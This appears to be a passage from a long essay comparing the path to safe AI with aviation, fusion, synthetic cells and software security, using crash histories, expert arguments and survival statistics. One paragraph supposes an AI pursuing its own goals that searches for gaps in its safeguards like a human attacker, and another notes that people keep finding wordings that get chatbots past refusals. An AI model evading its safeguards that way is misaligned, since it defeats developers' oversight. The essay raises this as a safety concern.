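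The investigators then used a scale model to work out where on the seabed the pieces would land if a cabin failed like this in the air. Searchers found the crucial piece there within hours. It was a section of roof with two openings for radio aerials, covered by fiberglass panels, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954*. The metal there showed clear signs of fatigue. Neither the Elba aircraft nor the one in the tank first broke at a square passenger window, though popular accounts blame those windows.

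De Havilland's own tests had suggested that the Comet's cabin was safe. Its test fuselage lasted 16,000 pressure cycles, well beyond the planned life of 10,000 flights, yet the aircraft lost near Elba and Naples had made only 1,290 and 900 flights. The test fuselage lasted longer because engineers had already used it to prove the cabin's strength, pumping it up to twice the normal pressure when the rules required only 1.33 times. That permanently stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had gone through this, so the fatigue test was misleading. The engineers had also calculated only the average stress around the corners, which hid the much higher peak.

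From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. De Havilland published its findings, which helped its competitors. Boeing and others built their jets so that if one part cracked, neighboring parts would carry the load. Later standards also require an aircraft with a crack to stay safe until an inspection is due to find the crack. A redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958, the same month as the Boeing 707, and de Havilland had lost its lead.

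Fatigue still caused accidents after that. In 1988 cracks between the rivets of an Aloha Airlines jet joined up, and part of the cabin blew off at 24,000 feet, according to the University of Illinois' *Fatigue Failure Examples*. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft.

### How one crash protects later flights

The Comet inquiry succeeded because investigators had the wreckage and could test a similar aircraft. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the inquiry, later proposed recording pilots' voices and instrument readings. Airliners now carry such recorders, which preserve evidence that a crash might otherwise destroy.

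Independent investigators then have to interpret the evidence. Under an international convention, the country where an airliner crashes is responsible for the investigation, which is meant to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The investigators can only recommend changes, but regulators can make repairs compulsory for every aircraft of the same type. One crash can therefore lead to repairs on thousands of aircraft, even if some airlines would prefer not to pay for them.

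Near misses can teach the same lessons without anyone dying, if people report them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly hit the same hill after misunderstanding the same type of instruction. They had told their own company, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. In 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began collecting confidential reports from pilots and controllers so the whole industry could learn from them.

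Many countries still do parts of this poorly. IATA found that only 63 percent of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 produced a report that met international obligations. In Africa, the figure was 19 percent. Africa also had the highest accident rate in 2025, but regions differ in other ways, so the missing reports may explain only a little of its higher rate.

### How control slipped with the 737 MAX

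Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines that tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could cause it to force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on its behalf.

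In October 2018 this failure brought down a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying, although its analysis suggested that the fleet might have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime without a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear a corrected version until November 2020.

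The two 737 MAX crashes happened within roughly half a million flights, a rate of about four per million, close to that of jets in 1969. Boeing now reports 0.27 fatal crashes per million departures for the MAX, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 family. The MAX's rate has fallen because the corrected aircraft has made millions of flights without another fatal crash.

Sixty-five years after the Comet, a manufacturer again misjudged a new design, and the aircraft again kept flying until a second crash. The system eventually corrected the fault, but the industry's excellent safety record did not protect passengers on a new model whose designers and regulator had made mistakes.

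### LeCun's turbojet

In 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, according to the news site TechSpot. The comparison assumes that turbojets had not yet been invented. Whittle applied for his patent in January 1930, but his engine didn't run for another seven years, so no one could see what went wrong with it until then.

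In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun argued that engineers make technology safe by starting with limited versions and correcting them over decades. He said people who fear superhuman AI imagine developers switching on a finished system that immediately takes over. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and sending it across the ocean with a thousand people aboard, without testing it. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but preventing them takes expertise gained by working on actual engines. In his view, nobody has a good design for superhuman AI yet, so nobody can know which fears are realistic or how to address them.

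The Comet supports much of this argument. Its fatal weakness was in the cabin, at a spot that depended on details of a design that did not exist in 1930. Someone worrying about jet safety then would probably have thought about exploding engines. Even de Havilland's engineers, with the aircraft in front of them, didn't find the weakness until people had died. Airliners became safe through decades of such corrections, although TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process.

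But people in 1930 could have done some useful work without a finished jet. They already knew about fatigue, and they could have studied how it affects thin metal or planned how to investigate crashes. LeCun's argument works better against detailed safety plans for an unknown machine than against general research that would help with many designs.

The argument also assumes that today's AI is not an early version of superhuman AI. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes a session in which LeCun called large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, a dead end on the way to superintelligence. If he is wrong, engineers already have something to test and refine, and the comparison with 1930 is out of date.

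### Barak on the time it took

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak expects future AI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, which would let safety researchers start learning now. But aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometer roughly a hundredfold, even though airlines had strong reasons to prevent crashes. Barak argues that AI "will not" become safe on its own just because customers want it to, and that "We don't have 50 years" to make it safe.

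A hundredfold fall over 50 years means the death rate halved about every seven and a half years. To achieve the same in ten years, AI developers would have to halve the rate of harm from their systems every year and a half. Barak uses the figures only as a comparison, and aviation's record doesn't limit how fast AI safety can improve. The fatal accident rate for jets fell at least sevenfold between 1959 and 1969, halving about every three and a half years, perhaps because the worst early faults were also the easiest to find. But jet engineers were improving one kind of machine. Barak compares AI progress to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade, and lessons from one model may not apply to its successor.

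Barak also points out that airlines can measure success by whether people land safely. AI that can do almost any intellectual work could cause harm in almost as many ways as people can, including through fraud, misinformation or actions nobody asked for. A developer could reduce one harm without noticing that another was growing. This seems the more serious difficulty, because more money and testers might speed up refinement, but the testers would still need to know which harms to measure.

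An aeronautics professor interviewed by Stanford University (2025) credits aviation's record partly to incremental progress and some risk-taking, and worries that people will depend on AI before they properly understand it.

### Brooks on airplanes and the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares the history of AI with that of flight, but mainly to predict when human-level AI will arrive. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* likens AI research from 1956 onward to balloons, kites and gliders, and the later arrival of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to that of an engine light enough for powered flight. In Brooks's view, the AI of around 2020, when he was writing, resembled the airplanes of 1910. It would transform the world, but it was dangerous, and later engineers would replace nearly all of its technology.

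This analogy compares building human-level AI to reaching the Moon. No amount of work on airplanes would have got anyone there, because the trip required rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks adds that nobody knows how hard human-level AI is to reach. On a planet with twice Earth's diameter and the same density, surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might not be powerful enough to reach orbit.

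Brooks admits that the belief came first and the analogy afterward, so the analogy explains the belief but is not evidence for it. A reader objected that there is only empty space between Earth and the Moon, whereas between current AI and human-level AI there are many useful systems to build and learn from. Language models have improved a great deal since 2020, which supports the objection but does not prove that they will reach human level.

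If Brooks is right, people have more time before human-level AI arrives, but less of what they learn from today's systems will help make it safe. Six decades of experience with airplanes did not prevent the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts during a test on the launch pad. If human-level AI needs a new design, as Brooks and LeCun think, the safety record of current models may be a poor guide to how safe it will be.

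### Why engineers could keep learning from crashes

The aviation record strongly supports one premise of LeCun's argument, because engineers made a dangerous machine far safer by correcting it after failures, most of which they had not foreseen. It cannot support the other premise, that every failure will be limited and survivable.

A plane crash does limited damage because an airliner carries only a few hundred people. The deadliest accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. The three Comet crashes killed 99. People could still recover the wreckage, ground the aircraft and change the design, and no crash could have prevented that work. Even thousands of successful corrections are therefore not evidence about whether refinement can make a technology safe when its first serious failure might be final, as some researchers fear of superhuman AI.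 Aviation is a good model for AI failures that do stay limited, provided that developers report them and let outsiders investigate.

### The four dates

For aircraft, the lenient definition of controlled use relies on a limit that the FAA set out in 1982. A failure in an airliner's systems that would cause a crash should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The reasoning behind this limit, which British regulators had developed earlier, started from a record of about one serious accident per million hours. About a tenth of those came from failed systems, and regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures of this kind:

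1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

So the limit roughly matched what airliners were already achieving. The strict definition is the industry's goal of no fatal accidents. For jet engines, controlled use begins in 1985, when the FAA allowed airliners with only two of them to fly up to two hours from an airport.

| Measure | Aircraft, lenient | Aircraft, strict | Jet engines |
|---|---|---|---|
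| Discovery | 1809 | 1809 | 1930 |
| Demonstration | 1903 | 1903 | 1937 |
| First use | 1911 | 1911 | 1944 |
| Controlled use | 1982 | Not reached by late 2026 | 1985 |
| Time to controlled use | 173 years | At least 217 years | 55 years |
| Gap between use and control | 71 years | At least 115 years | 41 years |

Starting with the Wright brothers instead of Cayley cuts the lenient total for aircraft to 79 years. No single scientific discovery made jet engines possible, so their 1930 date is that of Whittle's patent application. Counting only passenger service, which began in 1952, shortens the gap for jet engines to 33 years.

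## Fusion power, synthetic cells and secure software, where control has not arrived

Gene editing, nuclear power and aviation have all reached controlled use by at least a lenient definition, which is partly why writers on AI choose them as comparisons. Technologies that nobody has mastered tend to be left out, because there is no time to mastery to measure. Leaving them out creates survivorship bias, which makes mastery look more certain and faster than it is.

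Counting only the technologies that engineers have already mastered can make progress look much faster than it is. Suppose engineers began work on 100 technologies 80 years ago and had a 1 percent chance of mastering each one in any given year. By now they would have mastered about 55, in 35 years on average. If they kept going until they had mastered all 100, the average would be 100 years. The average for the 55 is lower because it leaves out every technology that takes more than 80 years.

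Other technologies are missing from lists of successes because people gave up on them. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a bomber that could fly on nuclear power, but never flew one. From 1962 to 1983 American government scientists tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide, but never showed that it worked. People are still working on fusion power, synthetic cells and secure software.

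### Fusion after the bomb

In November 1952, the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off fusion. Fission went from a bomb to a power station in nine years, but 74 years after the 1952 test, no fusion plant supplies electricity.

Fusion is hard to start because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. Only at around 100 million degrees do enough of them collide with the force needed to fuse, and fuel that hot flies apart almost at once. Physicists call the problem of holding it together confinement. A bomb has to do this only for an instant, but a power plant has to keep the heat in for longer, or set off tiny explosions again and again, without being wrecked.

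In 1955 John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out how well fusion fuel had to be confined, as Wurzel and Hsu explain in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021). The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each fusion produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and can keep the fuel hot, and a neutron, which escapes with the rest of the energy. The fuel's electrons also radiate energy away, the same kind of loss that kept nuclear explosions from igniting the atmosphere. Heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density, so making the fuel denser does not change which is larger. Heating exceeds radiation only above about 50 million degrees. Above that temperature, success depends mainly on the fuel's density multiplied by how long it keeps its heat. Engineers can therefore hold a thin gas in magnetic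 fields for seconds, or crush a pellet so hard that it burns before it flies apart.

Researchers measure progress by the gain:

gain = fusion energy released ÷ energy supplied

The energy gain of a fusion experiment depends heavily on where physicists measure the energy supplied. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, crushes fuel pellets with 192 laser beams. On December 5, 2022, one shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, the first time a controlled fusion reaction had produced more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) gives the energy inputs needed to calculate three different gains for that shot.

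| Energy supplied | Megajoules | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching the fuel capsule | About 0.25 | Around 10 |
| Laser light reaching the target | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| Electricity from the grid | About 300 | 0.01 |

The laboratory celebrated the target gain of 1.5, but for a power plant, the ratio of fusion energy to electricity used matters more. Kritcher (2023), a Livermore physicist, put the electricity at more than 300 to 400 megajoules, and TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) put it at about 422. On any of these figures, the fusion energy was about 1 percent of the electricity or slightly less.

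At that laser's efficiency, a plant that turned 40 percent of its fusion energy into electricity would need a target gain of

300 ÷ 2.05 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 370

just to run its own laser. More efficient lasers would reduce this a great deal. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power probably requires a gain of at least 100 with lasers, or 20 with magnets.

### Where fusion stood in late 2026

In April 2025, NIF set its record by producing 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a target gain of 4.13. According to LLNL (2026), the laboratory has since lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it repairs worn equipment. A proposed upgrade to 2.6 megajoules could allow yields above 30 megajoules, a gain of about 12. NIF is used mainly for weapons research, so its managers are not trying to build a power plant.

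Predictions about the National Ignition Facility (NIF) have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. It opened in 2009 and missed its 2012 target for ignition. In 2016 the agency that oversees it doubted that it would ever achieve ignition, but it did in 2022, with better fuel capsules and about 10 percent more laser energy.

Magnetic machines have not reached a gain of 1. The highest gain in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that confines fuel with magnets, is about two-thirds, which the Joint European Torus in England reached in 1997. In 2023 the same machine released a record 69 megajoules in one experiment, but at a gain of 0.37, as Wurzel and Hsu report in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). The researchers were practicing long pulses for its successor, ITER, not trying to raise the gain.

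ITER, an international tokamak in southern France, should reach a gain of 10. Europe delivered its last section of the vacuum chamber in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). By the end of November, workers had installed seven of the nine modules that form the chamber and its magnets (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). But operators do not plan to use deuterium and tritium together until 2039, four years later than the 2016 plan (24tv.ua, *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*).

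Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, hopes to pass a gain of 1 much sooner with SPARC, a smaller tokamak with very strong magnets. The company's chief marketing officer answered the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away by saying "It's actually two years away" and that SPARC would start in 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *The 'Power Move'*, 2026). In July 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was about 80 percent complete but had no update on when it would be finished (Power Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*).

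Even if SPARC succeeds, a power plant would still have to run continuously, survive years of neutron damage and make its own tritium, which researchers have so far managed only in the laboratory. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He expects a commercial reactor around mid-century, after about ten years of testing. His estimate seems more credible than the startups' dates because it allows for testing, and because the startups need to promise early results to raise money.

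Fusion power has taken so long mostly because it is hard to make it work. If a reactor's confinement fails, the fuel cools and the reaction stops. Including fusion helps correct lists of successes, but it is weak evidence about how long AI safety will take, because AI systems already work well enough for people to use.

### Copying a genome and designing one

In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced a cell with a synthetic genome. Its researchers ordered the known DNA sequence of a bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, in about a thousand short pieces. They joined the pieces in yeast into a genome of 1.08 million letters and moved it into a cell of a related species. The cell began making the proteins the new genome specified, and it multiplied. A single missing letter in an essential gene had delayed the project for many weeks.

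The institute then tried to find out how much of the genome a cell could do without. Its first design for a smaller genome, based mainly on what biologists knew about genes, did not produce a living cell. Its scientists succeeded in 2016 after disrupting genes throughout the genome to see which ones the bacterium needed. The resulting cell had 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in a laboratory. The researchers could not say what 149 of those genes did.

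The Venter team used sequences and a living cell that evolution had already produced. Their work resembled copying out a computer program in an unfamiliar language, then deleting lines and testing after each deletion. A typist could produce a shorter working program this way and still not know how to write a new one. To design a bacterium from scratch, biologists would have to choose proteins that work together and control when the cell makes each one. Even with only 473 genes, there are more than 111,000 pairs of genes that might interfere with each other.

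### The "Electric Bacilli" argument

*Bioanchors 2: Electric Bacilli*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, questions confident forecasts that AGI is near. It compares building AGI with building a synthetic bacterium that can do everything natural bacteria do, including repair itself and evolve, without borrowing their design.

Through an enormous amount of trial and error, evolution gave natural bacteria solutions to the problems of staying alive. Biologists can read the genome that contains those solutions, but this does not enable them to invent new ones. Someone designing a synthetic cell could skip the parts of the genome that are redundant or accidental, but nobody knows which parts those are, so nobody knows how much work is left.

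A partial success can be real and still reveal little about how much work remains. The 2010 synthetic cell is alive, but its makers copied the hard part. A language model can write some programs, but it learned from programs that people had written. The paper therefore argues that such performance probably does not show that developers know how to build a mind that comes up with its own ideas.

Tests of particular abilities have the same weakness. Suppose a skeptic, asked to name something synthetic life can't do, says it can't process the sugar fructose. A few months later, someone adds enzymes to a blob of oil, and the blob processes fructose. The blob passes the test but is hardly closer to being a bacterium. Fusion researchers can measure their progress better, because they know they need a gain of about 100 from lasers and have reached about 4, whereas nobody has a comparable number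 for synthetic life or AGI.

The author calls the comparison "far from a perfect analogy", partly because biologists understand genomes better than anyone understands minds, and partly because it is less clear what would count as success in synthetic life. The author also accepts several common reasons to expect fast AI progress, such as heavy investment and the use of AI in AI research. The post gives no date for synthetic life, which might come next year, though probably not, or might take 50 years or more.

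The analogy has trouble explaining why AI systems keep gaining general abilities although nobody has a theory of how to design a mind. The post follows an earlier debate on this point between Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, and the AI researcher Abram Demski. Tsvi argued that a strong mind needs many ideas about how to think, that evolution found them through a very rich search, and that people have found few of them. Demski conceded that a model trained to imitate human writing might stall near human level. But developers have since begun to have models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and to train them further on the reasoning that worked, so these models no longer learn only by copying people.

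Demski also pointed out that researchers trying to make AI more capable can usually fail and try again. They can fix one weakness after another without a full theory, and they may not have to fix them all. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, it could also help find the remaining ideas, whereas a bacterium with a copied genome can't help design the next one.

*Bioanchors 2* partly answers this. Biologists can already make proteins evolve in the laboratory, sometimes with better results than human designers get, but they can't simply direct that process toward making a living thing. AI training may be limited in the same way. The disagreement is about whether practice on checkable problems produces a general ability to form new ideas or only success on more kinds of problem. Since the debate, models have become much better at mathematics and programming, which favors Demski, but a supporter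 of the analogy could dismiss this as another partial success. If supporters can dismiss any number of successes this way, they won't be able to tell when the analogy has become wrong. The analogy is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of AGI within a few years, but it doesn't justify a confident forecast of several decades.

Biology has a small example of progress without a design theory. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used an AI model trained on DNA to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Of roughly 300 genomes, 16 worked, even though the researchers did not understand every design choice in them. The virus is far simpler than a cell, since it has only about 5,400 letters of DNA and relies on its host's machinery.

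If AGI arrives in this way, the missing theory may delay safe control more than it delays AGI. Developers could build a working system without being able to explain important parts of it, as the Venter team built a working cell but could not explain 149 of its genes.

### Why software security is never finished

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. By a rough estimate, it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. It copied itself so often that many of them became unusable.

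One way it got in was through a service that reported who was using a computer. The service set aside space for 512 characters of input but did not check the input's length, and Morris's program sent 536. The extra characters overwrote the part of memory that determined what the computer did next, so it began running instructions sent by Morris's program. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

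They soon fixed that service, but similar mistakes continued. In 2012 a programmer added a feature to OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web used, and again left out a length check. Until others discovered the flaw in 2014, anyone who knew of it could read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70 percent of the security flaws it fixed each year still involved mistakes in handling memory.

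Software remains insecure partly because of careless programming and partly because attackers adapt to defenses. When operating systems stopped running instructions from areas of memory meant for data, attackers learned to chain together fragments of the program's own code. Designers then randomized where that code sat in memory, and attackers looked for a second flaw that would reveal its location. By contrast, after De Havilland's engineers strengthened the Comet's cabin, nobody looked for its next weakest spot in order to break it.

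An attacker also turns rare failures into common ones. A one-in-a-billion fault may be rare enough for an airliner, but a software flaw triggered by only one input in a billion can still be dangerous, because an attacker who finds that input can send it every time.

Programs have also grown too large to check completely. In 2009 Australian researchers published a mathematical proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, a system of 30 million lines, smaller than today's Linux kernel, would take about 70,000 person-years. The proof also assumed that the hardware worked as described. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that can extract secrets even from correct programs by exploiting how processors guess which instructions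 come next.

Software keeps changing, and each new feature can bring new flaws that undo some of the progress in securing it. A fix also protects only the computers whose owners install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious weakness in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that weakness to infect more than 200,000 computers that lacked the fix, including many in British hospitals. Aviation regulators can require repairs to aircraft, but no one can require fixes on all the world's computers.

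Software security has improved in places. Google reported that the share of Android's security flaws caused by memory mistakes fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in languages that prevent such mistakes. Even if programmers nearly eliminate one kind of flaw, attackers can still steal a password or tamper with an update.

### Whether AI is more like software than aircraft

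Software is the better comparison for deliberate misuse. People keep finding wordings that get chatbots to give help their developers trained them to refuse. Developers respond with more training, and people try other wordings. A new model may fail where the old one was secure. Unlike the seL4 team, AI developers also can't write an exact specification of what it means for a model to do as its users intend, and they can't trace most bad behavior to a faulty line of code they could correct.

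Mistakes that nobody provokes, such as a wrong answer to a medical question, are more like engineering failures. Developers can measure how often they happen and try to reduce the rate. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also correct it for every user at once, which Microsoft could not do with Windows in 2017. The company loses that advantage if it releases the model for others to download.

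An AI that pursued goals of its own would be harder to classify. It might search for gaps in its safeguards as a human attacker does, but its developers would have built it. Alignment researchers are trying to use that control to remove the motive to attack, which security engineers can't do with human attackers. If they succeed, this part of the problem could end. People could still misuse AI, and the history of software suggests that guarding against misuse would require permanent maintenance. Society can tolerate that for software because most break-ins do limited damage, but it would be a poor arrangement for AI systems that could do irreversible harm before anyone fixed them.

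### The four dates

The count of years for fusion starts in 1934, when Ernest Rutherford, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck fused deuterium nuclei in Cambridge. For synthetic cells it starts in 1953, with the discovery of DNA's double helix. For software it starts in 1936, when Alan Turing showed that one machine could carry out any computation given the right instructions. Controlled use of software here means that the software resists deliberate attack well enough to keep harm within an accepted limit.

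| Measure | Fusion power | Synthetic cells | Secure software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1934 | 1953 | 1936 |
| Demonstration | 2022 | 2010 | 1948 |
| First use | Not reached | Not reached | 1951 |
| Controlled use | Not reached by late 2026 | Not reached by late 2026 | Not reached by late 2026 |
| Time to controlled use | At least 92 years | At least 73 years | At least 90 years |
| Gap between use and control | Not begun | Not begun | At least 75 years |

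The demonstration dates for fusion and synthetic cells are generous, because no fusion machine has produced more electricity than it consumed and no one has built a cell from a genome designed from scratch. The software dates mark the first program to run from a computer's own memory, in Manchester, and the first computers in regular government and business use. Early computers had few hostile users, so counting from the 1988 worm may be fairer to programmers and gives at least 38 years.

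## How long it took across the cases and in larger samples

By a lenient definition, six of the nine technologies described so far have reached controlled use. Recombinant DNA was the quickest, taking 29 years from the underlying discovery, and aircraft took 173. The other three have still not reached controlled use after at least 73 years.

| Technology | Discovery | Demonstration | First use | Controlled use | Time to controlled use | Gap between use and control |
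|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1953 | 1973 | 1982 | 1982 | 29 years | None |
| Nuclear weapons | 1938 | 1945 | 1945 | 1977 | 39 years | 32 years |
| Power reactors | 1938 | 1942 | 1954 | 1990 | 52 years | 36 years |
| Jet engines | 1930 | 1937 | 1944 | 1985 | 55 years | 41 years |
| Gene therapy and editing | 1953 | 1990 | 1990 | 2023 | 70 years | 33 years |
| Aircraft | 1809 | 1903 | 1911 | 1982 | 173 years | 71 years |
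| Synthetic cells | 1953 | 2010 | Not reached | Not reached | At least 73 years | Not begun |
| Secure software | 1936 | 1948 | 1951 | Not reached | At least 90 years | At least 75 years |
| Fusion power | 1934 | 2022 | Not reached | Not reached | At least 92 years | Not begun |

### What the nine cases have in common

The wait from discovery to demonstration ranges from 4 years for reactors to 94 for aircraft, so the date of a discovery is a poor guide to when a technology will first work. The later stages vary less. All seven technologies that reached practical use did so within 12 years of demonstration. In every case except recombinant DNA, the technology was then in use for more than 30 years before it came under control, or it is still not under control. Of the six now under control, four got there 32 to 41 years after practical use began.

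That cluster may reflect the history of regulation as much as the technologies, which would make it a poor rule of thumb. Five of the six dates of controlled use fall between 1977 and 1990, when American officials were setting numerical limits on several kinds of risk. Nuclear weapons, power reactors and jet engines all entered use between 1944 and 1954, so any date of controlled use between 1977 and 1990 would have given a gap of 23 to 46 years.

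The length of the gap seems to depend most on whether a technology is useful before anyone has controlled it. Armed forces wanted atomic bombs long before the bombs had code locks, and companies can still run payroll on insecure software. A fusion reactor that can't confine its fuel is useless, so its failures have put almost nobody in danger. Recombinant DNA had no gap, partly because a drug company could not have sold insulin from bacteria that made it unreliably, and partly because the feared hazard turned out to be tiny.

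Fast feedback helps less than one might expect. Biologists can see the result of an experiment on bacteria within days, whereas the leukemias caused by early gene therapy took years to appear and severe reactor accidents have come decades apart. But aircraft engineers had plenty of feedback, and aircraft still have the longest gap of any that has closed, partly because new designs kept bringing new faults. The severity of a failure can both help and hinder learning. A ruined reactor gets far more attention than one dead patient, but the damage is too great for engineers to learn by letting many reactors fail.

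Good theory did not guarantee fast progress either. Physicists understood why a reactor would be controllable before they built one, while jet designers could not predict metal fatigue in a cabin. Yet reactors and jet engines took almost the same time to come under safe control. Fusion researchers have known roughly what they have to achieve since 1955, but there is still no working fusion power plant.

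The number of people who have to cooperate may matter more. Leading biologists could get a small field to pause by asking. Nuclear weapons involved a handful of rival governments, and anyone with a computer can attack software. But the nine cases differ in at least five ways, so they can be made to fit almost any explanation. They also aren't all independent, since three start with the discovery of the double helix and two with the discovery of fission.

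### A survival estimate

Medical researchers also have to deal with unfinished cases, because some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published what became the standard way to include them. Each time a case finishes, the calculation updates the share still waiting:

new share = old share × (1 − cases finishing now ÷ cases still under observation)

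An unfinished case counts among those under observation for as long as anyone has watched it, then drops out without counting as a finish. The nine technologies give these steps:

| Years since discovery | Technology that finishes | Cases still under observation | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Recombinant DNA | 9 | 1 × 8/9 = 0.89 |
| 39 | Nuclear weapons | 8 | 0.89 × 7/8 = 0.78 |
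| 52 | Power reactors | 7 | 0.78 × 6/7 = 0.67 |
| 55 | Jet engines | 6 | 0.67 × 5/6 = 0.56 |
| 70 | Gene therapy and editing | 5 | 0.56 × 4/5 = 0.44 |
| 173 | Aircraft | 1 | 0.44 × 0/1 = 0 |

The share of cases not yet under control first falls below half at 70 years, so the estimated median is 70 years. The median of the six finished cases is 53.5 years, so leaving out the three unfinished ones makes control look 16.5 years faster.

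The last step, which takes the share still waiting from 44 percent to zero, means very little because it depends on one case. Synthetic cells, software and fusion drop out at 73, 90 and 92 years, leaving only aircraft. If aircraft were counted from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, they would finish at 79 years, with three cases under observation, and the share still waiting would fall to a more believable 0.44 × 2/3 = 0.30. The median would stay at 70 years.

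The gap between use and control can be calculated only for the seven technologies that people have used. The median gap is 36 years, or 34.5 years without software.

Unfinished cases matter much more under the strict definitions, which count, for example, the deliberate use of nuclear weapons and require routine correction of most inherited diseases. Under these definitions, only recombinant DNA and jet engines, which have a single definition each, are finished. The share still waiting never falls below 78 percent, so there is no median. The median of the finished cases alone is 42 years, shorter than the 53.5 years under the lenient definitions. Using that figure would make control seem to come sooner under a stricter standard, only because the slow cases had been left out.

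The 70-year figure is still very rough. Even if the nine cases were a random sample, a standard 95 percent range for the median would run from 39 years to at least 92. The method also requires cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, but fusion, synthetic cells and secure software are on the list because they are unfinished. Including them probably makes 70 years too long. The 53.5-year figure is too short for the opposite reason, since it comes from a list of famous successes.

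### How long medical research takes

Medicine offers larger samples. In a 2008 article in *Science*, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues examined 32 treatments that earlier studies had claimed were effective. Those studies were published between 1990 and 2004, and each had been cited at least 1,000 times. The researchers traced every treatment back to the first paper or patent that described how to prepare, isolate or synthesize it. The median wait was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took 14 to 44 years, according to the passages quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The median rises to 27 years if the count starts from the first description of any drug of the same type.

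This interval ends with a famous claim that a treatment works, not with its reliable use. Later research contradicted or weakened some of these claims, and the median wait for those treatments was 44 years, compared with 17 for the ones that held up. Vitamin E, for instance, had been available for decades before studies credited it with implausibly large benefits. Some of the longest waits were therefore a sign that a treatment did not work, rather than that good science moves slowly. The citation threshold also favors treatments for common diseases. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) points out that it excluded bone marrow transplants and every recombinant protein, including insulin made in bacteria.

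Starting from well-known treatments also leaves out the ideas that never became treatments. An earlier study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), instead began with 101 articles published in major science journals from 1979 to 1983, in which researchers promised new ways to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the discoveries had led to a published randomized trial and five to a licensed treatment, only one of which doctors used widely. A survival curve for these discoveries would have no median, because 95 percent had no licensed use after about twenty years. Most of those would probably never have one, since a discovery that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely did so later. The success rate is low partly because scientists promise cures so freely, but a 24-year median for successes still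 leaves out the many discoveries that fail.

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, measured a longer interval. They took the 138 new drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2014 and counted how many papers scientists had published each year about the molecule each drug acts on or copies. For 102 of the drugs, the total number of papers, N, followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale:

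log N = log L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the eventual ceiling on the number of papers, r is the rate of growth and t₀ is the midpoint. McNamee and colleagues treat the point where the curve bends upward most sharply, 1.32/r years before the midpoint, as the start of serious research. They call the field established from the point where the curve levels off most sharply, 1.32/r years after the midpoint.

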